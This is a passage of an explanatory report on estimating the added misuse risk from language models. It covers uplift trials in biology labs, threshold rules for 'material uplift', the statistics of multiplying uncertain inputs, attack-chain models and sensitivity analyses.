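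Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and answered again. The institute had also asked them for the probability that a human-caused outbreak would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. This time, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Most had badly overestimated how useful language models would be, but not lowering the outbreak estimate makes sense if they thought novices' laboratory skill contributed only a small part of the risk.

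### From a trial's ratio to a change in risk

To test this connection, the institute asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25% of people with language models and 5% of people without them completed the core tasks. The uplift factor would be 5. Under this scenario, the median estimate of the risk of an outbreak slightly more than doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

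A simple calculation can produce that gap. Suppose that of the 0.3%, only 0.1 percentage points come from people held back by a lack of laboratory skill, and the other 0.2 come from laboratory accidents, states and trained scientists. If AI makes the first part five times larger and leaves the second alone, the total is 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7%. If half the participants succeeded, ten times the 5% rate, the same split gives 1.2%, close to the median of 1.3% the institute reports for that case. The forecasters did not describe their reasoning this way, and other explanations fit too, such as doubt that one trial would reflect what real attackers can do.

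In the worked example, applying an uplift factor of 5 to every attempt gives an added risk of $4 million a year, twice the developer's limit. If the factor applies to only a third of the baseline risk, the added risk is about $1.3 million and the developer can release the model. The trial result would be the same in both cases, so the decision would depend on how much of the baseline risk the factor applies to, which no trial measured.

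The same problem arises when attackers differ in skill. Suppose that eight of the ten yearly attempts come from novices with a 0.025% chance of success, and two from trained people with a 0.4% chance. The average is still 0.1%. Suppose also that the model multiplies the novices' chance by 4 and the trained people's by 1.5. The added risk is $0.6 million from the novices and $0.4 million from the trained people. The total of $1 million matches the overall factor of 2 that the developer assumed. The novices make 80% of the attempts but account for only 20% of the baseline risk, so their factor gets a 20% weight in the average (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 2). A developer who ran a perfect trial on novices and applied its factor of 4 to everyone would calculate an added risk of $3 million and refuse to release the model.

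For a related reason, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, recommend reporting uplift separately for each kind of user. They think people with some university training may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. States and other well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms, since they can already do a lot, but even a modest gain for them could matter more.

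Several conditions of the Active Site trial also differ from those in the formula, and they bias the result in different directions. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, so the 6.6% baseline is far too high to use as the chance that an attack succeeds. The safety filters were off, so in the notation of AISI's example safety case, the trial compares *p*<sub>pre</sub> with *p*<sub>none</sub>, and a developer still has to estimate how much its safeguards lower *p*<sub>pre</sub>. But participants stopped after eight weeks, while a determined attacker might continue for a year. In AISI's model, a faster attacker is more dangerous, so the language-model group's quicker progress could matter even though few people finished. Nobody knows whether that lead would have led to more completions or disappeared as the others caught up.

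The participants may also have made poor use of the models. They had four hours of training, and 40% of the language-model group never uploaded an image, although a model can comment on a photograph of an experiment. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so extra use alone would probably not have helped. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

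### Other tasks, other people, newer models

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists ten earlier uplift studies alongside its own. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The table shows six of the eleven, including an exercise by the research organisation RAND and a trial by OpenAI.

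| Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 teams (RAND, 2024) | Planning an attack | No significant difference |
| 50 experts and 50 students (OpenAI, 2024) | Answering questions about biological threats | At most a mild gain, not significant |
| 10 novices (2025) | Laboratory work | Trend in favour of AI, too few people to tell |
| 57 novices (2026) | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times more accurate |
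| 153 novices (2026) | Laboratory work | 0.79 for the core tasks, about 1.4 for a typical task |
| 527 people with little training (2026) | Written attack plans | Material uplift in one weapon category of four |

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The models were mostly of the same generation as those in the Active Site trial. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This interval begins almost where the one for a typical laboratory task ends. If the developer in the worked example used 4.16 in the formula, it would calculate an added risk of about $3.2 million and hold the model back. With 1.42, the added risk would be about $0.4 million.

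The most likely reason for the gap is that the tasks differed. A language model can supply most of the answer to a written question, but it can't handle cells, and participants in both arms of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different kinds of study. They also report an objection to the laboratory result, made in a later analysis, that hands-on skill is less of an obstacle than people suppose. If that is right, the computer study may be the better guide to the risk, even though it is further from laboratory work.

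Results also depend on the model. In Anthropic's own planning trials in 2025, with eight to ten people per group, the factor was 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, two models of the same generation. New models also came out during the Active Site trial. The language-model group got GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so its treatment changed partway through. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then there were specialised biology tools that no participant had used. Developers may already have replaced the tested models by the time a paper appears.

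Repeating the trial would take another eight weeks of laboratory time and a new group of volunteers. The alternative is to forecast the result. After learning about the 2025 trial, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected 7% of a language-model group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts could be too high or too low. Forecasters had overestimated how much language models would help in the laboratory, but the institute's earlier biorisk panel had predicted that AI would reach a certain test result only after 2030, although AI had already reached it.

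### A rule for calling uplift material

Many company safety frameworks ask whether a model gives novices "significant" or "material" help, and leave open how much that is. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, propose criteria that a company sets before the trial begins. They define who counts as a non-expert and which stages of an attack a study must cover, and then give a two-part test. A model provides material uplift on a measure if the improvement over public tools is

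- statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for testing many measures at once, and
- at least 10% of the range of the scale, for example ten points on a scale from 0% to 100%.

Both must hold in two comparisons. The first is between people who wrote a plan with the model from the start and people who wrote one using only the internet. The second is between the plans people had already written and their revisions after they got the model on a second day, to see whether the plans improved.

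The researchers tried this on an unreleased model with 527 people, who made plans that nobody carried out. Experts who did not know which plans had involved the model rated each stage for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. Only the radiological plans met the criteria for material uplift. The developers then added training data and updated their content filter, and on a retest the model no longer exceeded the criteria.

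Setting the test in advance prevents a company from choosing a lenient standard after it has seen the numbers, and requiring a minimum size prevents a very large trial from raising the alarm over a trivial difference. In the Active Site trial, the core sequence clearly does not meet the test. The language-model group did 1.4 percentage points worse, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points, so even its upper end is below ten. The cell-growing task came closer. Its gain of 13.6 points was large enough, but the probability of a gap that large by chance alone (the *P* value) was 5.9%, just over the 5% limit. Among people who attended nearly all sessions, the gain was 17.2 points and the *P* value 2.5%. That passes at 5% but fails after correction for the five tasks, which lowers the limit to 1%. The trial also had no second-day comparison, so no result could have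 met the full test.

The requirement for significance puts the burden of proof on the person who suspects danger. A trial with ten participants will almost never reach significance, so a model tested that way will almost always be judged safe. Safety cases instead treat a system as unsafe until the evidence shows otherwise. A more cautious rule would require the upper end of the interval to be below the limit. The core-sequence result would still pass, but the cell-growing result, with an upper end of 28 points, would not. Requiring success in both comparisons has a similar weakness, since an attacker who can only use the model to improve an existing plan is still better off.

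The uplift factor in the risk formula is a ratio, which can be huge when the baseline is tiny, even if the chance of success rises by less than the ten-point minimum. In the worked example, a model that raised the chance of success from 0.1% to 10% would fall just short of the minimum, at 9.9 points. Its uplift factor would be 100, and the added risk would be $99 million a year, about fifty times what the developer allows. A rise from 50% to 60%, by contrast, meets the minimum with a factor of only 1.2. Gupta and colleagues designed the rule for experts' ratings of plans, where scores are rarely so close to zero, and it may work well there. But a model that passes their test could still exceed a threshold for expected harm.

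The framework has a separate criterion for the chance of success itself, which compares the experts' average estimates with the record of past plots. For biological plans, the limit for mass casualties was 4%. The researchers based this on the four of 89 known plots that had caused at least ten casualties, because none had caused 100, the scale the plans aimed at. The technical experts put the chance of success at 2.6% on average, and the experts on terrorist operations put it at 19.6%. The framework uses the lower figure, which is under the limit, and the higher one is nearly five times the limit.

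## Multiplying uncertain numbers

Trials and expert panels can give a range for each input, but the release decision depends on the product of the inputs. A product of uncertain numbers is usually more uncertain than any of the numbers in it. Its average can also be many times higher than the figure a developer gets by multiplying best guesses.

In the worked example, the developer's best guesses gave an added risk of $1 million a year, half its limit. Suppose the developer now asks its experts how far off each guess could be and gets these ranges, which are invented for the example.

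| Input | Best guess | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| Chance of success without the model | 0.1% | 0.01% to 1% |
| Uplift factor minus one | 1 | 0.2 to 5 |
| Damage per success | $100 million | $20 million to $500 million |

Each true value has a 90% chance of lying inside its range, and the best guess is the median. The range for the chance of success extends a factor of 10 above and below the best guess, and the other three ranges extend a factor of 5. Real ranges can be about as wide. For example, SaferAI's range for the number of ransomware groups was 1 to 40.

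Suppose also that the inputs are independent, so that learning one would tell the developer nothing about the others, and that each follows a lognormal distribution. This is a curve for quantities that cannot be negative, and the logarithm of such a quantity follows the ordinary bell curve. If a range extends a factor *k* each way, the standard deviation of the logarithm is

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln k}{1.645}$$

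because 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre. That gives 0.978 for a factor of 5 and 1.400 for a factor of 10. Multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms, and for independent inputs the squares of the standard deviations add up too:

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = 3 \times 0.978^2 + 1.400^2 \approx 4.83, \qquad \sigma_{\text{total}} \approx 2.20$$

The median of the product is still $1 million. Its 90% interval runs from $27,000 to $37 million, a factor of about 37 in each direction (*e* to the power 1.645 × 2.20). The added risk has a 38% chance of exceeding the developer's $2 million threshold.

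### Mean and median

The mean of a lognormal quantity is higher than its median:

$$\text{mean} = \text{median} \times e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

Here that is $1 million × *e*<sup>2.42</sup>, or about $11 million. A simpler case shows why. If the number of attempts is equally likely to be 2 or 50, each a factor of 5 away from 10, the average is 26, because the higher value is 40 above 10 and the lower value is only 8 below it.

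The mean matters because of how developers word the claim. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which sets out AISI's example, defines the limit as large-scale harm above a threshold T "in expectation". Anterola and colleagues also argue that misuse thresholds should rest on expected harm. If the limit applies to expected harm, the developer in the worked example has to compare $11 million with $2 million and should not release the model, even though none of its best guesses has changed.

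This can be reasonable even though the true added risk is probably below the limit (a 62% chance) and very probably below the mean (86%). A developer that made the same decision for many models, with different errors each time, would cause harm close to the mean on average, and most of it would come from the few releases where it had been badly wrong. Murray and colleagues note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount. Under a rule based on that probability, the developer could release the model only if it tolerated a 38% chance of exceeding its limit.

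The reversal also depends on what the experts meant by a best guess. For independent inputs, the mean of the product equals the product of the means. If 10, 0.1%, 1 and $100 million had been means, their product, $1 million, would have been the correct expected harm, and the developer could have released the model. With the same relative spread, the median would then be about $90,000 and the chance of exceeding the threshold about 8%. The formula requires means, since *a* and *D* are expected values, but experts' best guesses tend to be most likely values, which are lower than the means.

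For the developer's original decision to stand, the mean must stay under $2 million. If all four ranges were equally wide, each could extend no more than a factor of about 2.6 either way. Even uplift, the only input that researchers have measured in trials, is not known that precisely. For a typical task in the Bayesian analysis of the Active Site trial, the uplift factor minus one is 0.42, with an interval from −0.26 to 1.62. A lognormal range cannot include the negative values, so the worked example assumes that the model never hinders an attacker.

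### The top five per cent

About 71% of the $11 million mean comes from the 5% of cases in which the added risk is above $37 million, and the experts said very little about that part of the curve.

The release decision is less sensitive than the figure to the top 5% of cases. If the developer counted those cases as zero, the rest would still contribute about $3.2 million, which is over the threshold. A curve with hard limits does not help much either. If each input were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and could not go far beyond its 90% interval, the mean would be $10.8 million.

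A fatter tail makes more difference. Suppose the range for damage stays at $20 million to $500 million, but above $500 million each doubling of the damage cuts the chance of exceeding it by about 53%. Mean damage rises from $161 million to about $396 million, and the mean added risk from $11 million to $27 million. If each doubling cut the chance by only half, the mean would be infinite. Real losses have an upper limit, but the mean then depends on where the analyst sets it. An analyst could not distinguish these curves using the four numbers that SaferAI's experts gave for each estimate.

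Murray and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their own models. Their experts describe their uncertainty about average damage, and people find it hard to judge intuitively how likely and how bad an extreme event would be. They therefore think their method probably underestimates total risk where tails are fat, and they recommend modelling the tails separately. The curve they fit to quantities also has a maximum value, which keeps the tail short. Even so, the mean of the human experts' risk distribution in their ransomware model was above the middle half of the results. The mean is also above the middle half in the worked example, where that range ends at $4.4 million.

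### Inputs that rise together

So far the four inputs have varied independently, but they are likely to rise and fall together. An expert who underrates AI may set every input too low. Attackers may try more often when they are more likely to succeed, and Murray and colleagues concede that their method leaves out the link between the number of actors and the chance of success. They also mention under-elicitation, in which testers fail to bring out everything a model can do, which would lower the estimates in every risk model at once.

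Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The next table shows the worked example recalculated with a fairly weak correlation of 0.3 between every pair of logarithms.

| | Independent inputs | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $1 million | $1 million |
| 90% interval | $27,000 to $37 million | $7,000 to $140 million |
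| Mean | $11 million | $91 million |
| Chance of exceeding $2 million | 38% | 41% |
| Share of the mean from the top 5% of cases | 71% | 91% |

The mean is eight times higher, although every range in the developer's file is unchanged. When one input is high, the others now tend to be high too, so the extreme products are larger and more common. The chance of exceeding the threshold barely changes, so a limit on that probability would be much less sensitive to correlation than a limit on expected harm, though it would not account for how large the harm might be.

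Correlation makes the simulation less reliable. With independent inputs, a Monte Carlo simulation of 10,000 draws estimates the mean with a standard error of about 11%. With the correlation, the standard error is about 91%, so two runs of the same program could give very different answers. A developer can avoid this problem here by using the formula for the mean, but most real models have no such formula.

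SaferAI's simulation keeps each expert's estimates together but draws the main factors independently within each expert's answers. It therefore captures only the correlation that comes from differences between experts.

Correlation can also be negative. Suppose experts estimate the chance of success by dividing known successes by estimated attempts. If they overestimate the attempts, they will underestimate the chance, and the two errors will partly cancel. A correlation of −0.5 between these two inputs, with the others independent, would halve the mean to about $5.6 million. So the developer needs to know how its experts arrived at their numbers.

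### A precedent from astronomy

The Drake equation estimates how many civilisations in our galaxy we could detect. It multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form, the share of suitable planets on which life begins, and how long a civilisation remains detectable. Many published estimates are large, yet nobody has detected a civilisation. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that it comes largely from putting a single number on each factor, which amounts to claiming certainty about all of them.

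"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a toy example in which nine factors multiply to give the probability that a civilisation arises at a star. Each factor is known only to lie between 0 and 0.2. If each is set to the midpoint of 0.1, the probability is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10<sup>−44</sup>. If a computer instead draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21.45% of the time.

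The expected number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations, because the midpoints are means and the factors are independent. The median falls to about 9, and many draws give far fewer. Replacing point estimates with distributions changes the mean only if the point estimates were not means, as in the developer's case, but it changes the probability of an extreme result whether or not they were.

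Sandberg and colleagues applied two methods to the Drake equation. First, they collected published estimates of each factor, then repeatedly drew one at random for each and multiplied the draws. The results had a mean of 53 million civilisations and a median of 100, and 30% were below one. Second, they chose their own distribution for each factor, based on what scientists know about it. This gave a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32, with a 52% chance that the number was below one.

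The gap between mean and median is far larger than in the worked example, but the researchers wanted to know how surprising an empty galaxy would be. That depends on the low end of the distribution, whereas an expected-harm threshold depends on the high end. Someone who applied a limit on the expected number of civilisations would call this galaxy crowded, although we are more likely than not to be alone in it. Likewise, a developer could truthfully say, from the same distribution, that the added harm is probably small and that the expected harm is too high.

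Most of the spread in the second calculation comes from one factor, the chance that life begins on a suitable planet. The researchers gave the underlying rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude (powers of ten) and a median of one origin of life per planet, a high value that works against their conclusion. Even with every other factor fixed at the most optimistic published value, they found a 41% chance of fewer than one civilisation. Their conclusion could therefore hold even if the median is badly chosen, but it depends on the large standard deviation, which they defend with arguments from chemistry and genetics.

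Misuse models have less support for the widths of their ranges, and the mean is very sensitive to those widths. If the range for the chance of success in the worked example extended a factor of 20 each way instead of 10, the mean added risk would double to about $22 million.

Sandberg and colleagues treat their factors as uncorrelated in the main calculation. They checked two ways in which conditions on different planets might be linked and found a modest effect. The developer cannot assume that correlation matters as little in its own estimate, where a weak correlation multiplied the mean by eight.

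### Multiplying along a chain of steps

The chance of success is often a product too. An attacker who wants to hold a company to ransom has to get into its network, move from machine to machine, steal or lock the files, and so on. Murray and colleagues take their steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' methods that groups them under 14 aims. They calculate the chance that the whole attack succeeds as

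$$P(s) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B)$$

Here *s* is success in the whole attack and *s*<sub>i</sub> is success at step *i*. The vertical bar means "given", and ∏ means the product of the terms. *B* is the AI system's score on a test of hacking skill, or a baseline value for a world without useful AI. Each expert estimates how likely an attacker is to get through a step, given that the attacker got through the previous step and has an AI of a certain ability.

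The condition matters because attackers differ. Suppose half of them are skilled and get through any step 90% of the time, while the other half get through only 10% of the time. Across all attackers, the average success rate for each step is 50%. The table compares three ways of calculating the chance of getting through the whole chain.

| Number of steps | Treating steps as independent | Conditioning on the previous step only | Correct value |
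|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 33.6% | 36.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 8.4% | 17.4% |

Nearly all attackers who reach the tenth step are skilled. Treating the steps as independent ignores this, as if a new, randomly chosen attacker attempted each one, and underestimates the risk by a factor of more than 170 over ten steps. Multiplying the success rates for the Active Site trial's core tasks produced the same kind of error, though a smaller one.

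Murray and colleagues argue that it is enough to condition each step on the previous one, because an attack fails if any step fails. This works if nobody can attempt a step without having passed all the earlier ones, since passing the previous step then implies passing those before it. But they point out that the steps of an attack can come in a different order and that attackers may repeat some of them. Where the order is loose, success at one step is weaker evidence about an attacker than success at all the earlier ones, and the calculated chance can be too low, as in the third column. The experts also have to picture only the attackers who have got that far. An expert who keeps thinking of a typical attacker will answer 50% each time and end up with the second column.

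The links between steps can also make an attack less likely to succeed. A break-in might work but leave traces that help defenders catch the intruder later. SaferAI's model records each step as either a success or a failure, so a break-in that leaves traces counts the same as one that doesn't.

#### Adding steps

Each extra step multiplies the estimate by a number no greater than 1. If an expert is reluctant to go above 95% for any step, the estimated chance that a ten-step attack succeeds is at most about 60%. If each step is split in two and the expert is still reluctant to go above 95%, the maximum falls to about 36%, although the attack is the same.

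Murray and colleagues have rules against this. They leave out a step if failing at it would not stop the attack, and they avoid counting one kind of failure twice. For example, if the chance of getting malicious code to run already allows for antivirus software, they may set a separate step for evading defences to 100%. They sometimes also treat preparation as certain to succeed, because an attacker who fails at it never launches the attack, and the estimated number of attempts should already reflect that. The estimate then includes any help AI gives with preparation only if the experts remember to count it in a later step.

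To save work, the researchers also did not ask how AI would change steps with a baseline chance of success of 85% or more. Skipping one such step can miss an improvement by a factor of at most 1.18, from 85% to 100%. Skipping four steps at 85% could miss an improvement by a factor of 1.9, nearly as large as the whole uplift factor in the worked example.

Dividing an attack into more steps makes each step easier to match to a test of the AI system and shows where the attack is most likely to fail. But in their methodology paper the researchers warn that experts estimating narrow parts may each have a different mechanism in mind, so the combined figure may not describe any attack that could happen. By contrast, an expert asked for the overall chance that a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on the record of how often they succeed, without knowing how they do it.

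#### Leaving out other routes

Attackers who fail one way may try another. If an attacker can try several independent routes and needs only one to work, the chance of success is one minus the chance that they all fail:

$$P = 1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)(1 - p_3)$$

Suppose a software flaw works 20% of the time, a deceptive email 15% and a stolen password 10%. Together they give a 39% chance of getting in. A model that includes only the software flaw gives 20%. SaferAI's method can combine alternative techniques within a step this way, and has a separate rule for cases where trying one technique rules out the others. But each of its cyberattack models follows a single main path. Modellers can add a "leak" term for routes nobody thought of, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity.

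When a shared cause makes routes or steps tend to succeed or fail together, assuming independence overstates the chance of success if any one route is enough and understates it if every step is necessary. For example, if half of companies are well defended and block all three routes, while each route works twice as often against the other half, each route's average success rate is unchanged but the chance of getting in falls from 39% to 33%. A model that makes both errors could be wrong in either direction.

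Leaving out attack routes can also distort the uplift factor. Suppose AI raises the chance of exploiting a software flaw from 20% to 40%, an uplift factor of 2. If attackers can also use a stolen password, which works 15% of the time with or without AI, the chance of getting in rises from 32% to 49%, a factor of only about 1.5. An estimate therefore overstates uplift if it omits a route that AI does not help with, and understates it if it omits one that only AI makes possible.

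A safety case also depends on a chain of claims. The example safety case has three, and the calculated figure supports only one of them. If a developer is 95% sure of each claim and treats them as independent, it can be only 86% sure of all three. In the other 14% of cases, the model may be too dangerous to release even if the uplift figure is accurate. Murray and colleagues note that high confidence in the main claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim beneath it.

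### Cautious values for every input

A developer that distrusts its best guesses may choose a deliberately high value for each input, as the example safety case requires. It then does not need to describe a whole distribution and can tell a regulator that any error overstates the risk.

If the developer in the worked example sets all four inputs to the upper ends of their ranges, the added risk is 50 × 0.01 × 5 × $500 million, or $1.25 billion a year. Each value has a 1 in 20 chance of being too low, but if the inputs are independent, the true added risk has only about a 1 in 1,700 chance of exceeding $1.25 billion. That figure is 34 times the 95th percentile of the added risk, which is $37 million, and more than 100 times the mean. Setting each input at about its own 80th percentile would give the 95th percentile of the added risk.

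The gap between the 95th percentile of the product and the product of the upper ends widens as a model includes more inputs. With ten independent inputs, each ranging from one-fifth of its median to five times its median, the 95th percentile of the product is about 160 times the median, while the product of the upper ends is nearly 10 million times the median. SaferAI's ransomware model has ten factors, although six are probabilities and cannot exceed 1.

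Environmental regulators met the same problem with Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up contaminated land. According to *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, the Environmental Protection Agency aimed for no more than 5–10% of the people potentially exposed to face a cancer risk above its goal. The paper argues that the agency's own guidance, which prescribed the methods and exposure values for the calculation, distorted this aim. Limiting the share of people above the goal to 5–10% does not require using a value from the top 5–10% for every input in the formula.

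Clymer and colleagues also warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening AI companies unnecessarily, and they leave the design of reliable but less conservative ones to future research. In the worked example, the developer would need safeguards that remove about 82% of the added risk to bring a mean of $11 million below the threshold, and 99.84% if it started from $1.25 billion. A developer that could achieve the first reduction but not the second would hold back a model that met its own standard for expected harm. After a few false alarms like this, staff might also stop taking the figure seriously.

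If the stacked figure is below the threshold, the developer can usually release the model without arguing about the shapes of the distributions. This doesn't always hold, because the mean can exceed the product of the upper ends. For example, if the correlation between the logarithms were above about 0.68, the mean would exceed $1.25 billion.

### When caution lowers the figure

A high value is cautious only if raising the input raises the result. Underestimating how long safeguards last is always cautious, because it raises R(post) and does not change R(none). It is harder to choose a cautious value for the baseline chance of success. An expert worried about bioterrorism may set it high to be safe, but the formula subtracts the baseline risk. If the expert in the worked example raises the chance without the model from 0.1% to 0.15% and leaves the chance with it at 0.2%, the added risk falls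 from $1 million to $0.5 million.

The same change has the opposite effect if the experts state the model's help as an uplift factor. With a baseline of 0.15% and a factor of 2, the chance with the model is 0.3% and the added risk rises to $1.5 million. A developer can't tell whether a high baseline is cautious until it knows whether the experts estimated the chance with the model directly or as a multiple of the baseline.

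Similarly, assuming that attackers persist for longer can lower the estimate of the harm an assistant adds. The assumption may seem cautious because it gives attackers more time to get past the safeguards, but it also gives them more time to succeed without the assistant. Suppose a novice has no chance of success at first and reaches a 0.3% chance after two years alone, or after one year with the assistant, and neither chance rises further. If attackers give up after 18 months, the assistant adds $3 million a year to the expected harm (10 × 0.003 × $100 million). If they persist for three years, it adds nothing, since they would have reached 0.3% without it.

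Clymer and colleagues recommend an upper bound for *Q*, the number of harmful requests an attacker makes per day, to keep the safety case conservative. That is cautious if the experts also conclude that an attacker who gets more answers is more likely to succeed. If they leave the curve for the unprotected assistant (*p*<sub>pre</sub>) unchanged, a higher *Q* lowers the calculated risk. In the earlier illustration, an attacker who made 10 requests a day needed 20 days for the requests and 40 for the safeguards. An attacker who makes 20 requests a day over the same 20 days has 400 requests to get past the safeguards, which takes 80 days at the same rate. The attack then lasts 100 days instead of 60, so more attackers give up.

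## What sensitivity analyses show

A sensitivity analysis varies a model's inputs or form to see how much the result, or the decision based on it, changes. In the worked example, the 90% interval for the added risk runs from $27,000 to $37 million a year. The developer wants to know which of its four guesses causes most of that spread, and whether better evidence about one of them could settle the release decision.

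### Changing one input at a time

The simplest analysis moves one input to each end of its range and leaves the other three at their best guesses.

| Input | Range | Added risk at each end | Value that brings the added risk to $2 million | Chance that the true value is higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 2 to 50 | $0.2 million to $5 million | 20 | 24% |
| Chance of success without the model | 0.01% to 1% | $0.1 million to $10 million | 0.2% | 31% |
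| Uplift factor minus one | 0.2 to 5 | $0.2 million to $5 million | 2 | 24% |
| Damage per success | $20 million to $500 million | $0.2 million to $5 million | $200 million | 24% |

Any one of the four inputs can push the result over the developer's $2 million limit just by doubling. The chance of success has the largest effect because its range is the widest. The inputs are multiplied together, so a 10% change in any of them changes the result by 10%, and the ranking of their effects depends entirely on how wide a range the experts gave each one.

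Sensitivity also depends on how the analyst states the inputs. The table uses the uplift factor minus one. If the factor itself rises by 10%, from 2 to 2.2, the added risk rises by 20%. The effect is larger when the factor is closer to 1. At 1.42, the Active Site trial's estimate for a typical laboratory task, a 10% error in the factor changes the added risk by about a third.

Varying one input at a time misses the effect of errors in several inputs at once. If all four true values are 20% higher than the best guesses, the added risk is $2.07 million and the developer should not release the model, even though none of the four values is near the end of its range.

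### Sharing out the spread

A second analysis varies all the inputs together and calculates how much of the total spread comes from each. For independent lognormal inputs, the squared standard deviations of the logarithms add up to the total, which is 4.83 here. The chance of success contributes 1.96 of that, or about 41%. Each of the other three inputs contributes 0.96, or about 20%.

These are shares of the variance of the figure's logarithm, which measures how many times too high or too low the figure could be. If the variance of the dollar figure is used instead, the chance of success alone accounts for only about 5%, and each of the other inputs for about 1%. The remaining 91% comes from inputs being extreme together. Both calculations are valid, but a developer that quotes "41%" without saying which one it used leaves out important information.

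The shares suggest where to look for better evidence. The next table shows how the result changes if research narrows a range and confirms the best guess.

| What the developer learns | Mean added risk | Chance of exceeding $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | $11 million | 38% |
| Attempts per year to within a factor of 3 | $8.7 million | 37% |
| Chance of success to within a factor of 3 | $5.25 million | 35% |
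| Chance of success exactly | $4.2 million | 34% |
| All four inputs to within a factor of 3 | $2.4 million | 30% |

Narrowing the input that contributes the most spread halves the mean but leaves it at more than twice the limit. The chance of exceeding the limit hardly changes, because the median is only a factor of 2 below the limit. To reduce that chance to 5%, the developer would have to know all four inputs to within a factor of about 1.4.

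In practice, research also changes the best guess. If the developer learned before deciding that the exact chance of success was below about 0.048%, the mean added risk would fall under $2 million and it could release the model. Based on its experts' current estimates, there is a 30% chance of that. Learning the exact number of attempts would reverse the decision only if the number were below about three a year, which has a 10% chance. Evidence about the chance of success is three times as likely to change the decision, even though the chance of success accounts for only twice as much of the variance. However, a trial would need tens of thousands of volunteers to measure a chance of around one in a thousand.

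### Nine models of cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues ran sensitivity analyses on their nine cyberattack scenarios. For each scenario, they compared a world without useful AI, a world in which attackers have AI about as capable as the best systems of October 2025, and a world in which the AI can solve every test problem the researchers used. They looked at the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per attack.

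To find out which factor causes the uncertainty, they used a measure that the statistician Emanuele Borgonovo devised, called the delta index. Imagine drawing the curve that shows how likely each level of total risk is. Someone then tells you the exact value of one factor, and you redraw the curve. Delta is half the area between the two curves, averaged over all the values the factor might have:

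$$\delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\, E\left[\int \left|f(y) - f(y \mid x_i)\right| dy\right]$$

Here *f*(*y*) is the original curve, *f*(*y* | *x*<sub>i</sub>) is the curve after you learn factor *i*, and *E* stands for the average. A delta of 0 means learning the factor changes nothing, and 1 is the highest possible value. Unlike a share of variance, delta is the same whether the outcome is measured in dollars or in logarithms. In the worked example it is about 0.26 for the chance of success and about 0.16 for each of the other inputs.

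In all nine scenarios, knowing any single factor left most of the spread in total risk unexplained. Murray and colleagues conclude that all the factors contribute similarly to the uncertainty, which goes a little further than the finding. In the worked example, no single input explains the result either, yet one contributes twice as much variance as any other. The comparison between factors is also less clear because the simulation takes each draw from a single expert. A draw with a very high number of attackers is more likely to come from a pessimist, whose other estimates are probably high as well, so delta attributes to one factor uncertainty that belongs partly to the others.

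Either way, a developer can't expect to fix these models by studying one factor well. The uncertainty also grew as the AI became more capable. In almost every scenario, the curve for total risk became wider and flatter. This is partly a matter of size, since larger numbers have larger absolute spreads. But when the researchers rescaled the human experts' curves for the ransomware scenario to remove that effect, the tails still became heavier with each step in capability. (The simulated experts, whose estimates differed from the humans' in other ways too, showed no such pattern.)

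In the worked example, being less certain about a stronger model would raise the expected harm even if the developer's best guess for the uplift factor stayed at 2. If the range for the factor minus one were 0.1 to 10 instead of 0.2 to 5, the mean added risk would rise from $11 million to about $18 million.

#### What drives the increase

Murray and colleagues also asked which factor contributes most to the increase in risk when attackers get AI. This is different from asking which factor is most uncertain, since a well-understood factor can still contribute a lot to the increase. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The method switches the factors one at a time from their values without AI to their values with AI, and records how much the total risk changes at each switch. Because the change can depend on the order, the method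 averages over all possible orders.

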